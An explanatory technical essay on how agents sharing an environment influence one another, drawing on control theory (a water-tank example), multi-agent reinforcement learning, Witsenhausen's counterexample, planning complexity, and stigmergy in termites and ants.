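# How AI systems affect one another through a shared environment

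## One feedback loop and what sharing an environment adds

AI systems that act on the same environment affect one another even if they never exchange a message. One system changes something, a second system observes the change and responds, and the response alters what the first system observes next. This happens between pricing programs in the same market and between language-model agents that edit the same files. Much of the theory predates these systems and comes from control engineering, the study of how to keep a quantity such as speed or temperature at a chosen value. A water tank is enough to illustrate its main ideas.

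Suppose several programs keep the water in one tank at a target level. Each can add or drain water through its own valve, and all of them read the same gauge, which shows only the water level. When one program adds too much water, the others can detect the rise but can't tell whether another program or rain caused it.

Each of these programs is an *agent*, a system that observes its environment and chooses actions that change it. The word covers simple controllers, programs that learn, and language models with tools. The *state* is the set of facts about the environment at a given time that, together with the agents' actions, determine what happens next. For the tank, these are the water level and any water already on its way through the pipes. An *observation* is the part of the state that reaches an agent, possibly late or with noise. Here it is the gauge reading. A *policy* is the rule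 that turns what an agent has observed into an action, such as "add four fifths of the missing water".

*Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008), a control engineering textbook, uses the word feedback for two or more systems that influence each other. The tank influences the program through the gauge, and the program influences the tank through the valve, so they form a *feedback loop*. Åström and Murray warn that reasoning from cause to effect becomes circular here, so one has to analyse the loop as a whole. Cutting the wire from the gauge opens the loop. The valve still changes the level but no longer responds to it.

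### One program on the tank

When only one program is running, it reads the error (the target level minus the actual level) at each step and adds enough water to remove a fraction k of that error. The new error is 1 − k times the old one. With k = 0.8, a tank that starts 10 centimetres low is 2 centimetres low after one step, 0.4 after two and 0.08 after three.

The number k is the *gain*, the size of a response relative to the change that caused it. Raising the gain speeds up the correction until k = 1, which removes the error in one step. At k = 1.5 the program overshoots. A level 10 centimetres too low becomes 5 too high, then 2.5 too low, and the swings die away. At k = 2 the swings stay the same size and continue forever. At k = 2.5 they grow, from 10 to 15 to 22.5, until the tank overflows or the valve reaches its limit. A loop is *stable* if the effects of a small disturbance stay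 small or die out, and this one is stable for any gain between 0 and 2.

If the tank leaks, so that the level drops by 4 centimetres at every step, the program with k = 0.8 no longer brings the error to zero. The level settles 5 centimetres below the target, where the correction (0.8 × 5) matches the leak. Åström and Murray call a response in proportion to the error proportional control. They describe the leftover error as its drawback and remove it with a further term that adds up past errors. The leaking tank is still stable in the sense they use for design, which is that bounded disturbances give bounded errors. If the leak never takes more than 4 centimetres a step, in the long run the level never strays more than 5 centimetres from the target.

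*Delay*, the time between a change and the response to it, does more harm than a leak. In the table, the program always uses k = 0.8, there is no leak, and the tank has been 10 centimetres low for a while before the program starts. Only the age of the gauge reading differs. A minus sign means the level is too high.

| Age of the reading | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
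| Current | 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One step old | 10 | 2 | −6 | −7.6 | −2.8 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.9 | −1.5 |
| Two steps old | 10 | 2 | −6 | −14 | −15.6 | −10.8 | 0.4 | 12.9 | 21.5 |

When its readings are old, the program keeps adding water after it has already made up the shortage. A delay of one step lowers the highest stable gain from 2 to 1, and a delay of two steps lowers it to about 0.62. A gain of 0.8 is therefore cautious when the gauge is prompt, but with a two-step delay it makes the water level swing more and more widely.

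Designers can compensate for a delay if they know how long it is. In Åström and Murray's example, a good thermostat turns the heater off before the room reaches the set temperature, because heat is still on its way. An uncertain delay is harder to design around. In *Adaptive Control*, Åström (1987) derived that, with a typical safety margin, the loop can correct only disturbances whose frequency, in radians per second, is below about 0.35 divided by the spread of possible delays in seconds. If the delay could be anywhere from 10 to 20 seconds, the controller can correct only disturbances that take longer than about three minutes per cycle.

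### From one decision-maker to several

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, describes the same loop in other terms. Its standard model of a single agent is the *Markov decision process*. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, define it by four components, which translate to the tank as follows:

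- a set of states S (the possible levels);
- a set of actions A (the possible valve settings);
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward R(s, a, s′), for instance minus the square of the new error.

Solving the problem means finding a policy that earns the most reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. For the tank without leak or delay, that policy is k = 1. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything from the past that affects what happens next. The level alone doesn't meet this condition for the tank with the slow gauge, because readings still in transit will move the valve later. The condition holds again if the state includes those readings.

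An agent often receives only an observation, not the whole state, which makes the model a *partially observable* Markov decision process. Maisonhaute and colleagues point out that the agent will respond the same way to two states that look alike, even when the best actions differ. It therefore needs a memory of past observations or a running estimate of the state.

When the other programs are switched back on, the matching model is the *partially observable stochastic game*. *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues) defines a version with a set of agents, a set of states with starting probabilities, and actions, observations and a reward for each agent. A single rule, P(s′, o | s, a), gives the probability of the next state s′ and observations o when the agents take actions a in state s. Here a lists every agent's action, all chosen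 at the same moment, and o lists every agent's observation. Each agent i then receives a reward R_i(s, a), which also depends on everyone's actions. The rewards may agree, as when all the programs have the same target level, or conflict, as when two have different targets. With a single agent, the game reduces to the partially observable decision process above.

In these formulas, *coupling* means that one agent's observations or rewards depend on another agent's actions. The agents may not be able to observe those actions. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each policy works from the agent's own history of actions and observations, and the environment determines whether the others' actions appear in that history. Often they do not, and *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (2019) adds that a player may not even know which of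 the others were active. Likewise, the programs on the tank cannot observe one another's actions or tell which of the others were active.

Only tiny games can be solved exactly. Bernstein and colleagues tried to solve one in which two stations share a broadcast channel. At each step a station sends or waits, two messages sent at once collide, and each station then gets a noisy signal of whether a message got through. The game has only five states, yet each station has 128 plans for three steps, 32,768 for four and more than two billion for five. On a machine with 2 gigabytes of memory, a search that kept every plan got through three steps. A search that discarded inferior plans kept about 1% of them at the fourth step but got no further. Each station has to consider the other's future plans as well as the state of the channel, and the two have no common estimate of either.

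### Acting under a policy and changing it

So far every policy has stayed fixed. The program reads the gauge, moves the valve and reads the gauge again, always with the same k. This is the *fast loop*, in which agents act on the state. A program might also review a day of errors and raise k from 0.5 to 0.8. That change is part of a *slow loop*, in which agents change their policies.

Åström described self-adjusting controllers in this way. An inner loop contains the process and an ordinary controller, while an outer loop estimates how the process behaves and resets the controller's parameters. Learning agents have the same structure. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, write a typical outer loop as θ ← θ + α∇J, where θ stands for the policy's parameters, J for its expected reward, and ∇J for the direction in which J rises fastest.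 The learning rate α sets the size of each change, so its role in the outer loop is roughly that of k in the inner one.

Memory makes it a little harder to tell a change in response from a change in policy. A program that averages its last ten readings may respond differently to the same level on two occasions without any change of policy, because a policy can take the whole history as its input. The same is true of a language model that responds to something it read earlier in a session, whereas retraining the model would change its policy.

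The split is useful because the two loops usually run at different speeds. Åström (1989), in a later paper also called *Adaptive Control*, explained how the method of averaging uses this difference. One holds the parameters fixed, calculates how the fast signals behave on average, and uses that average to find where the parameters drift. The theorems require slow adaptation, but in Åström's experience the approximation often holds when adaptation is fast.

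The slow loop can also fail by itself. In one of Åström's examples, the controller had to learn a single multiplier whose correct value was 1, using a model that left out a small lag in the process. With a test signal at a frequency of 3.9, the multiplier settled at 1.06 under one adjustment rule and at 21.5 under another. At 4.1, the first rule still gave a value close to 1, but the second had no stable value to settle at. The process itself was stable throughout. So when several agents share an environment, problems can arise in the fast loop between their controllers even if none of them learn, and agents that do learn can also cause problems through the slow loop.

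### What no longer holds when agents share

The one-agent model requires an environment whose rules don't change. Littman observed in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) that a Markov decision process can include other agents only as part of the environment, and therefore as "fixed in their behavior". If a second program always adds a litre to the tank when the level falls below some mark, the first program can safely treat it as part of the environment. But if somebody retunes the second program, the same valve setting at the same level has a different result, even though nobody has changed the tank.

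Littman's experiment with a simple soccer game on a four-by-five grid shows how much this can matter. A policy trained against a player that moved at random won 99.4% of its completed games against that player. The same policy, on the same grid and under the same rules, won 26.1% against a hand-written opponent. Chance played a part, and Littman thought a slightly different opponent could have reversed the result, which also suggests that the outcome depended on the opponent.

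Every Markov decision process has a best policy, but in a game each agent's results depend on everyone's policies and the rewards may conflict, so an optimum may not be well defined, as *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (2024) notes. Game theorists usually look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own.

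Sharing an environment also changes what a disturbance is. In the textbook case, disturbances come from outside and do not depend on what the controller does. The leak drains 4 centimetres a step whatever the program does, and the guarantee of at most 5 centimetres of lasting error depended on that. But the amount of water from another program's valve depends on the level, which depends on what the first program has just done. No one can state a bound for such a disturbance in advance without analysing both programs together. If the disturbance grows with the error, the rule that bounded disturbances give bounded errors does not help. Electricity grids may be a full-scale case. Their generators have to turn in step under largely local control, and Åström and Murray report slow, sporadic oscillations between distant regions after engineers joined regional grids together, though they do not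 trace the cause.

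## How one agent's action reaches what another observes

All the programs on the water tank changed the same water level and read the same gauge, so every action reached every program at the same time. Most shared environments have more parts. An agent acts on one part, and the change persists or decays there while some of it spreads to other parts. A second agent observes what arrives and responds. The effect can weaken, be delayed or stop anywhere along this path.

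### The path in a linear model

The simplest way to calculate such effects is a linear model, in which doubling an action doubles its effect and the effects of separate actions add up:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + Σ B_j u_j(t), y_i(t) = C_i x(t)

Here x(t) is the state at time t, written as a list of numbers, u_j(t) is agent j's action, and y_i(t) is agent i's observation. The matrix A describes how much of each quantity stays where it is and how much moves elsewhere in one step when no agent acts. B_j describes which parts of the state agent j can change, and C_i describes which parts agent i can observe.

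Suppose agent j increases its action by one unit for a single step, and no agent responds. One step later, the state differs by B_j from what it would have been. Each further step multiplies that difference by A, and agent i observes only the part that C_i selects. After τ steps, the difference in agent i's observation is C_i A^(τ−1) B_j. If this is zero for every τ, agent j's actions never affect what agent i observes.

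Suppose two cells of water sit in a row. At each step, half the water in cell 1 flows into cell 2, and half the water in cell 2 drains away. With levels measured from their usual values, this gives A = [[0.5, 0], [0.5, 0.5]]. Agent 1 reads and changes only cell 1, and agent 2 only cell 2. Agent 1 adds one extra unit of water at step 0.

| Steps after the push | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
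| Cell 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Cell 2, agent 2 does nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Cell 2, agent 2 responds | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |

One step after the push, there is no effect in cell 2, because the water needs another step to get there. The effect in cell 2 then stays at its largest for two steps, while cell 1 is already emptying. If the cells kept all their water instead of passing half of it on, the push would leave a lasting trace. Such traces let agents coordinate in a way that needs separate treatment.

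In the last row, agent 2 follows the policy u = −0.5y, so it removes water equal to half its reading. It can't prevent the first 0.5, which it has to observe before responding. After that the level falls faster, and the readings add up to 1 over time instead of 2. The same amount of water flows in from cell 1 as before, but half of it now leaves through agent 2's valve. Someone who watched only the level in cell 2 would underestimate agent 1's influence, because agent 2's response hides part of it.

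In the formula, agent 2's policy has become part of A, whose lower right entry drops from 0.5 to 0. One agent's influence on another therefore depends on both the environment and what every agent along the way does, so it changes when somebody retunes one of those agents.

Agent 2 cannot affect what agent 1 observes in this example. The upper right entry of A is zero, so no water flows from cell 2 to cell 1, and agent 2 cannot act directly on cell 1 or on anything else that agent 1 reads. A return path from agent 2 to agent 1 would require a flow from cell 2 to cell 1, a valve that lets agent 2 act on cell 1, or a gauge that shows agent 1 something about cell 2.

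Suppose a pump sends a quarter of cell 2's water back to cell 1 at each step, and only a quarter drains away. Three steps after the push, cell 1 is at 0.375 instead of the 0.25 it would be at without the pump. This happens whether or not agent 2 responds, because the pump is part of the environment. Agent 2's response reaches cell 1 one step later, when the level is 0.25 if agent 2 has been responding and 0.3125 if it has not. If agent 1 also adjusts its valve in response to its reading, the two agents form a feedback loop, possibly without either knowing it.

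### How influence fades with distance

Whether distant agents can ignore one another depends on what happens between them. In a longer row of the same cells, for example, each cell keeps half its water and passes half to the next, and agent 1 again adds one unit to the first cell.

| Cells away from the push | Highest level, nobody responds | Levels added up over time, nobody responds | Levels added up over time, every later agent responds |
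|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.313 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.176 | 2 | 0.002 |

When no agent responds, the wave gets lower and longer, but all the water eventually passes through every cell. When the agent at each later cell uses agent 2's policy, the total amount of water halves from one cell to the next. The influence then fades quickly with distance because the agents in between remove it.

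*Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) gives a more general result for reinforcement learning, the *exponential decay property*. It concerns Q_i(s, a), the total reward that agent i can expect if the system starts in state s with actions a and every agent then follows a fixed policy. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1. The property holds if any change to the states and actions of agents more than κ links away from agent i changes Q_i by at most cρ^(κ+1), for some constant c and some ρ below 1.

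The proof assumes that an agent's state in one step depends only on itself and its direct neighbours, that its policy uses only local information, and that rewards lie between zero and some maximum r̄. A change more than κ links away then takes at least κ+1 steps to reach agent i. Until then, agent i's expected rewards stay the same. After that, they can differ by at most r̄ per step, so the discounted differences sum to at most γ^(κ+1) r̄/(1−γ). The property therefore holds with ρ = γ and c = r̄/(1−γ).

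The bound shrinks with distance only because of discounting. In a row of agents, suppose each copies its left neighbour's state at every step, and the reward is 1 or 0 according to that state. A change at the far left travels the whole row without weakening. The property still holds, with the difference in value exactly at the bound, because agent i gives less weight to effects that come later. With γ = 0.9, the bound falls below 1% of the largest possible total reward once κ reaches 43 links. With γ = 0.99 it takes 458 links, so the bound is of little use for an agent that plans far ahead.

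*Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) notes that influence can fade faster, with ρ smaller than γ, if the system mixes, meaning that it forgets its starting state quickly. The property can then hold even for agents that care about their average reward and do not discount at all. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) tested this on a line of ten nodes, each with two states and three actions, with transition rules, policies and rewards drawn at random. The influence on the leftmost node fell exponentially with distance. This was a favourable test, because random rules tend to erase the past. Influence would not have faded this way along a line of agents that copy one another. *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022)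 makes a weaker assumption, that influence fades only as a power of the distance.

In practice, the decay property is used to justify truncation, in which each agent learns a value that depends only on agents within κ links, and to bound the resulting error. *Causality Meets Locality* (2025) builds on this. Truncation helps only in networks where some agents are more than κ links apart. On the single tank, every program is a direct neighbour of every other, as are agents that all read one price or edit one file, so the bound doesn't justify leaving any of them out.

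### Replacing the rest of the system with a forecast

Truncation ignores everything outside the neighbourhood, which introduces some error. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) describes *influence-based abstraction*, which keeps the effect of what lies outside the neighbourhood and drops only the details. The method applies to partially observable stochastic games whose state consists of separate variables.

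In the row of cells, everything upstream affects agent 2 only through the water that flows in from cell 1. If the other agents' policies are fixed, agent 2 can replace all the upstream cells and agents with a forecast, which gives the probability of each possible inflow at the next step, given what has happened in cell 2 so far. The history matters because past levels are evidence about the water still upstream and, if there is a return path, because agent 2's own past actions have changed what is upstream. Agent 2 then plans with a model of only its own cell and the forecast. Oliehoek and colleagues show that the best plan in this kind of reduced model is as good as the best plan in the full one.

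This defines exactly what one agent needs to know about the others, which is often very little. An exact forecast can still take a lot of computation, since it may require reasoning about the whole system over a long history. The forecast also assumes particular policies, so if somebody retunes an agent upstream, it becomes wrong even though nothing in cell 2 has changed.

### Actions that also inform

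Agent 2's response hid part of agent 1's influence from an outsider who watched the level, but agent 2 can recover that part. It knows how much water its cell keeps and what it did with its valve, so it can subtract the effects of both from its new reading to find the inflow. It can then use the inflow to work out how much water cell 1 held one step earlier.

Chen and Gündüz (2026), in *The Control Plant as A Communication Channel*, turn this subtraction into a way to communicate. Two agents, a leader and a follower, steer the same linear system towards a target state. Both observe the state perfectly, but only the leader knows the target, and they have no channel for messages. With w(t) for random noise, the system is

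x(t+1) = A x(t) + B_1 v(t) + B_2 q(t) + w(t),

where v is the leader's action and q the follower's. After each step the follower calculates x(t+1) − A x(t) − B_2 q(t), which equals B_1 v(t) + w(t). That is the leader's action as the environment transmits it, plus noise. The leader adds a small signal to its action that encodes the target. It bases the rest of the action only on information that both agents have, so the follower can subtract that as well and keep the signal.

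Chen and Gündüz proved that the follower's error about the target shrinks towards zero as long as the signal keeps some power in every direction. The signal also disturbs the system the two are trying to steer. A stronger signal informs the follower sooner but takes more control effort, so the leader has to compromise. In simulations, the pair performed nearly as well as would be possible if the leader could simply tell the follower the target.

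The follower's task is unusually clear because both agents know from the start what the message is about and both observe the state without noise. Without those advantages, even a problem in which two agents each take one action becomes very hard.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

The control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published the standard example in 1968. It looks like a textbook exercise. The state is a single number that starts at X0, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. In the notation of Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, two controllers then act in turn:

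1. Controller 1 observes X0 exactly and adds U1, which makes the state X1 = X0 + U1.
2. Controller 2 observes Y = X1 + N, where N is noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It subtracts U2, which leaves X2 = X1 − U2.

The two controllers share one cost, J = k² E[U1²] + E[X2²], where E is the average over starting states and noise. Both try to bring the final state X2 close to zero. Controller 1 knows the state, but its action adds to the cost. Controller 2's action adds nothing to the cost, but it has only a noisy reading of the state. If controller 2 also knew X0, the cost would be zero, because controller 1 could do nothing and controller 2 could bring the state exactly to zero.

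For a single controller with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise, the best policy is linear, meaning the action is a fixed multiple of the estimated state. Ho and Chu later proved the same for teams in which each agent knows everything that was known to the agents whose actions affect its observation. Witsenhausen's controllers don't meet that condition, because controller 1's action changes what controller 2 observes, but controller 2 doesn't learn X0.

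The usual test case is k = 0.2 and σ = 5. If controller 1 does nothing, X1 has variance 25, and controller 2's best use of its noisy reading leaves an average squared error of 25/26, or about 0.962. If controller 1 removes the whole state itself, its action incurs a penalty of 0.04 × 25 = 1. The best linear rule has a total penalty of 0.96, hardly better than doing nothing, because a linear rule can only stretch or shrink the range of states. Shrinking it enough to help controller 2 incurs a large penalty, and otherwise almost all of the noise remains in controller 2's error.

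A nonlinear rule can instead move the state to a value that controller 2 can identify from its noisy reading. For example, controller 1 could push every positive state to +4 and every negative state to −4, and controller 2 could use only the sign of its reading. If the state starts at 6.3 and the noise is −0.9, controller 1 pushes the state down by 2.3, for a penalty of 0.04 × 2.3² ≈ 0.21. Controller 2 reads 3.1, which is positive, so it subtracts 4 and leaves exactly zero. If controller 1 had done nothing, controller 2 would have read 5.4 and subtracted 5.19, leaving an error of 1.11 and a penalty of 1.11² ≈ 1.23.

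Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, use this rule in a proof that readers can check by hand. Controller 1's average cost is below 0.3634. Controller 2 gets the sign wrong only when the noise exceeds 4 in the wrong direction. This leaves an error of 8, but so rarely that it adds less than 0.0108 to the average cost. The total is below 0.3742, compared with 0.96 for the best linear rule. Witsenhausen's own rule used +5 and −5, and Lu and Li recalculated its cost as 0.404. The best spacing for two levels gives about 0.365.

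Nearly all of that cost comes from Controller 1, because it often has to push the state a long way. More levels would mean shorter pushes, but levels too close together are hard to tell apart through the noise. Tseng (2019) searched for the best compromise by computer in *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives*. The program stored each controller's rule as a long list of values and improved them one by one, sometimes by copying a better value from a nearby point. It reached a cost of 0.166897, less than a fifth of the cost of the best linear rule, with rules very close to the best known.

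The best linear pair is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither controller gains by changing its rule alone, even to a nonlinear one. If controller 2 multiplies its reading by a fixed number, controller 1's cost for each starting state is a quadratic function of X1, and a linear rule minimises it. If controller 1's rule is linear, X1 is normally distributed, and controller 2's best estimate is linear too. Two controllers that improved their rules in turn could therefore stay at a cost of 0.96. A signal is useful only if the receiver already interprets it, and the receiver has no reason to do so until the sender uses it.

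### What remains unknown about the optimum

The exact optimum for this test case was still unknown in November 2026, when Zhu and Başar wrote that even the two-stage problem had no known closed-form solution. They proved that an optimal pair of rules exists. Wu and Verdú had shown in *Witsenhausen's Counterexample* that controller 1's optimal rule is strictly increasing, which rules out flat steps such as +4 and −4. In *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025), Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous derived two coupled equations that hold when each controller's rule is best against the other's, and solved them numerically. A pair of rules can satisfy such conditions without being the best pair overall, as the linear pair does.

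In October 2026 Lu and Li determined when linear rules are optimal. They always are if σ is at most 1/2. For larger σ, they are optimal only if k is at or above an exact threshold, which rises towards 2 as σ grows. For σ = 5 the threshold is about 1.98, so the test case with k = 0.2 lies far below it. At or above the threshold, the best pair of rules is linear and essentially unique. Below it, every optimal rule for controller 1 is nonlinear, and the ratio of X1 to X0 does not converge as X0 grows. No formula that combines finitely many pieces of polynomials, exponentials and logarithms can describe such a rule. Simpler rules may still come arbitrarily close to the optimal cost, and Lu and Li expect numerical approximation to remain the practical approach.

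There is also a limit on how much better the unknown optimum can be. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (Grover, Park and Sahai, 2010) compares simple strategies with a lower bound on the cost of any strategy. Across the values of k and σ calculated, the better of linear rules and evenly spaced levels cost less than eight times the bound, and therefore less than eight times the optimum. That still leaves room for a much better strategy.

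Zhu and Başar extended the problem to three controllers that pass a signal along. The middle one has to interpret what the first did to the state and, in the same action, shape what the last will observe. They restricted the first two controllers to linear rules and searched numerically, again with k = 0.2. They found three ways to divide the work: the first controller does nearly everything, the first two share it, or both leave nearly everything to the last. When the starting state had a variance of 25, sharing gave the lowest loss, about 0.90 against 0.96 for the other two. Below a variance of about 21.9, it was better for the first controller to do nearly everything, and above about 28.2, it was better to leave nearly everything to the last. The best rules changed abruptly at these points, so a small change in a shared environment can require a completely different division of work.

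### How hard it is to plan for several agents

Witsenhausen's problem has a single number as its state and only two actions. Computer scientists have asked how the difficulty grows in general when agents share a reward but each receive their own observations. A complete plan for such an agent has to specify an action for every sequence of observations it might receive. With two possible observations per step, a 20-step plan has more than a million entries, and each agent's plan has to work with the others'.

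In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013), Bernstein and colleagues proved that the problem is *NEXP-complete*, even for two agents and a limited number of steps. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time that grows exponentially with the problem's size, and a NEXP-complete problem is as hard as any in that class. Therefore, no method can solve every case in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Unlike many statements about hard problems, this doesn't rest on an unproved assumption.

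*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares this with easier cases. A single agent that observes the whole state can find its best policy in polynomial time. If it has only partial observations, its problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory but possibly a great deal of time. It can still summarise its history in a single estimate of the state. Two agents with separate observations share no such estimate, which raises the difficulty to NEXP. If the agents act forever, whether a good enough policy exists is undecidable, meaning no program can answer the question correctly in every case.

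These results concern the hardest cases. A typical case may be easier, and a particular environment may have structure that simplifies planning, such as weak coupling or shared information. Chen and Gündüz's two agents avoid much of the difficulty because they both observe the state and know what the message is about. Agents may also do well without an optimal plan.

Changing only the distributions of the starting state and the noise can make Witsenhausen's problem much harder to approximate. With normal distributions, simple rules stay within a modest factor of the optimum. But *On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem* (2019) constructed versions in which the starting state is one of n whole numbers and the noise takes at most n² values. In these, even finding a strategy within a factor of almost n² of the optimum is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely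 believed conjecture is false. The controllers, their order and their information are the same in both cases.

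## Coordination through traces left in the environment

In 1959 the French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed an explanation of how termites build large nests without a plan or a supervisor. Each termite responds to what the colony has already built, and its additions change what the next termite responds to. Grassé called this *stigmergy*, from the Greek for "sign" and "work". *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (Theraulaz and Bonabeau, 1999) explains that the concept resolved the apparent paradox that insects in a colony work as if they were alone, yet their work fits together.

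The word now covers any coordination through *traces*, which are lasting changes that an action leaves in the environment and that other agents can observe. A trace lasts longer than agent 1's push in the row of water cells, which faded and so gave agent 2 only a limited time to respond. The agents don't need to be active at the same time or know that the others exist, and as Heylighen notes in *Stigmergy*, it doesn't matter who made a trace or for what purpose.

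*Ant algorithms and stigmergy* (Dorigo, Bonabeau and Theraulaz, 2000) describes how termites could build pillars by responding to traces left by other termites. The termites soak pellets of soil in *pheromone*, a chemical that other termites can detect, and at first drop them at random. Once a heap happens to reach a critical size, its pheromone attracts more termites carrying pellets, which makes the heap larger and more attractive. If there are too few builders, the pheromone disappears before the next termite passes, and no pillars form.

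A more recent paper, *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites* (Facchini, Rathery and colleagues, 2024), considers the evidence for a special building pheromone weak and tests whether the shape of the structure could be enough to guide building. The researchers gave termites a disk of damp clay with two small pillars and loose pellets that carried no pheromone. The termites picked up pellets all over the disk but dropped them mainly on the tips of the pillars and along the edge of the disk. The tips were both high and sharply curved, so further trials used a wall with a level top to separate the effects of height and curvature. In 7 of 11 such trials, the pellets piled up at the two ends of the wall, where the curvature is greatest but the height is the same as along the rest of the top. Water evaporates fastest from the places where pellets collected, and Facchini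 and colleagues think that termites sense the curvature through the evaporation.

### The work itself and separate markers

When termites respond to the shape of a pillar, the trace is the work itself. Biologists call this *sematectonic* stigmergy. When ants follow a pheromone trail, the trace is a separate marker that only influences other ants. Software has both kinds. *What's my model inside of?* (2024) gives a new blog post as an example of the first kind, and likes, annotations and links as examples of the second. Some markers are left unintentionally, such as records of which links people click. For language-model agents, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents and code repositories, where one agent extends what another has written, as well as comments on shared files and task queues.

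The distinction matters when a trace is wrong. A misleading marker can send agents to the wrong place but leaves the work intact, whereas a bad edit to a shared file damages the work and also influences whoever edits it next.

*Ledger-State Stigmergy* (Paredes García, 2026) describes both kinds of trace among trading programs and other agents on blockchains, which are shared records that every participant can read. A large trade on an automated exchange pushes that exchange's price away from the price elsewhere. Another program detects the gap and closes it by making the opposite trade. The two programs never exchange a message, and the price that links them is part of the exchange's normal operation. A marker, by contrast, would be a flag that labels a task as open. Flags are easy to read, but several agents may read the same flag at once and all try to claim the task, which wastes the effort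 of all but one. An agent may also claim a task and never finish it.

### Pheromone on two paths

Foraging ants leave pheromone as they walk, and other ants tend to follow the stronger trail. In an experiment by Deneubourg and colleagues, which Dorigo and colleagues recount, a bridge with two equally long branches connected a nest of Argentine ants to a food source. At first the ants chose at random, but a few more happened to take one branch. This made its trail slightly stronger, so more ants followed it, and the colony soon converged on that branch.

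Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989) used branches of different lengths in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*. The ants that happened to take the short branch both ways returned first, so that branch had more pheromone at that point and attracted more ants. The colony ended up on the shorter path although no ant had compared the two. But this worked only if both branches were there from the start. In 18 trials with a long branch twice the length of the short one, the short branch was added 30 minutes late, and the colony stayed on the long branch.

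A standard model of the trail, used in algorithms that imitate ants, is

τ(t+1) = (1 − ρ) τ(t) + Δτ(t)

Here τ is the amount of pheromone on a path, ρ is the fraction that evaporates in each round, and Δτ is the amount that ants add during the round. After n rounds, a fraction (1 − ρ)^n of any deposit remains. After three rounds, an eighth remains if ρ = 0.5, and almost three quarters remains if ρ = 0.1.

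The model also needs a rule for how ants choose a path. *Ant Algorithms for Discrete Optimization* (Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella, 1999) gives one that researchers obtained from trail-following experiments. The probability of taking a path is proportional to (τ + k)^h, where τ is the strength of its trail. The larger k is, the less difference a weak trail makes. If h is above 1, a strong trail attracts more than its proportional share of ants.

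For a worked example, take k = 5 and h = 2, with ten ants choosing in each round. Each leaves one unit of pheromone on the short path or half a unit on the long one, because a trip that takes twice as long allows half as many crossings. Both paths start without pheromone, and ρ is 0.5. On average:

1. Five ants take each path, which leaves 5 units on the short path and 2.5 on the long one.
2. The share of ants on the short path is now 10² / (10² + 7.5²), or 64%. Half the old pheromone evaporates, and with the new deposits the levels become 8.9 and 3.05.
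3. The short path now attracts 75% of the ants, and in the round after that 83%.

Now suppose the colony has used the long path for a long time before the short one opens, as in the experiment with the late branch. By then the trail on the long path has settled at 50 units if ρ = 0.1 and at 10 units if ρ = 0.5. The table gives the share of ants on the short path after it opens.

| Rounds since the short path opened | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | Eventually |
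|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow evaporation (ρ = 0.1) | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Fast evaporation (ρ = 0.5) | 10% | 20% | 33% | 51% | 71% | 85% | 95% |

The colony switches to the short path only if the old trail evaporates quickly. Otherwise the trail stays too strong for the few ants on the short path to change the colony's route.

Fast evaporation also erases the trails on good paths. Suppose the colony has settled on the short path and then no ants walk for ten rounds. When they start again, 98% still choose the short path if ρ = 0.1. If ρ = 0.5, the trail is almost gone and only half do, so the colony has to find the short path again.

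To avoid such traps, designers of algorithms raise ρ above biologically plausible values, as Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz (2000) note in *Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour*. In one algorithm, Ant System, simulated ants look for a short round trip through a set of cities. According to *Ant algorithms and stigmergy*, the algorithm worked best with ρ = 0.5 and performed poorly without evaporation. The ants also had to take the distance to the next city into account. When they followed pheromone alone, they all ended up making the same mediocre trip.

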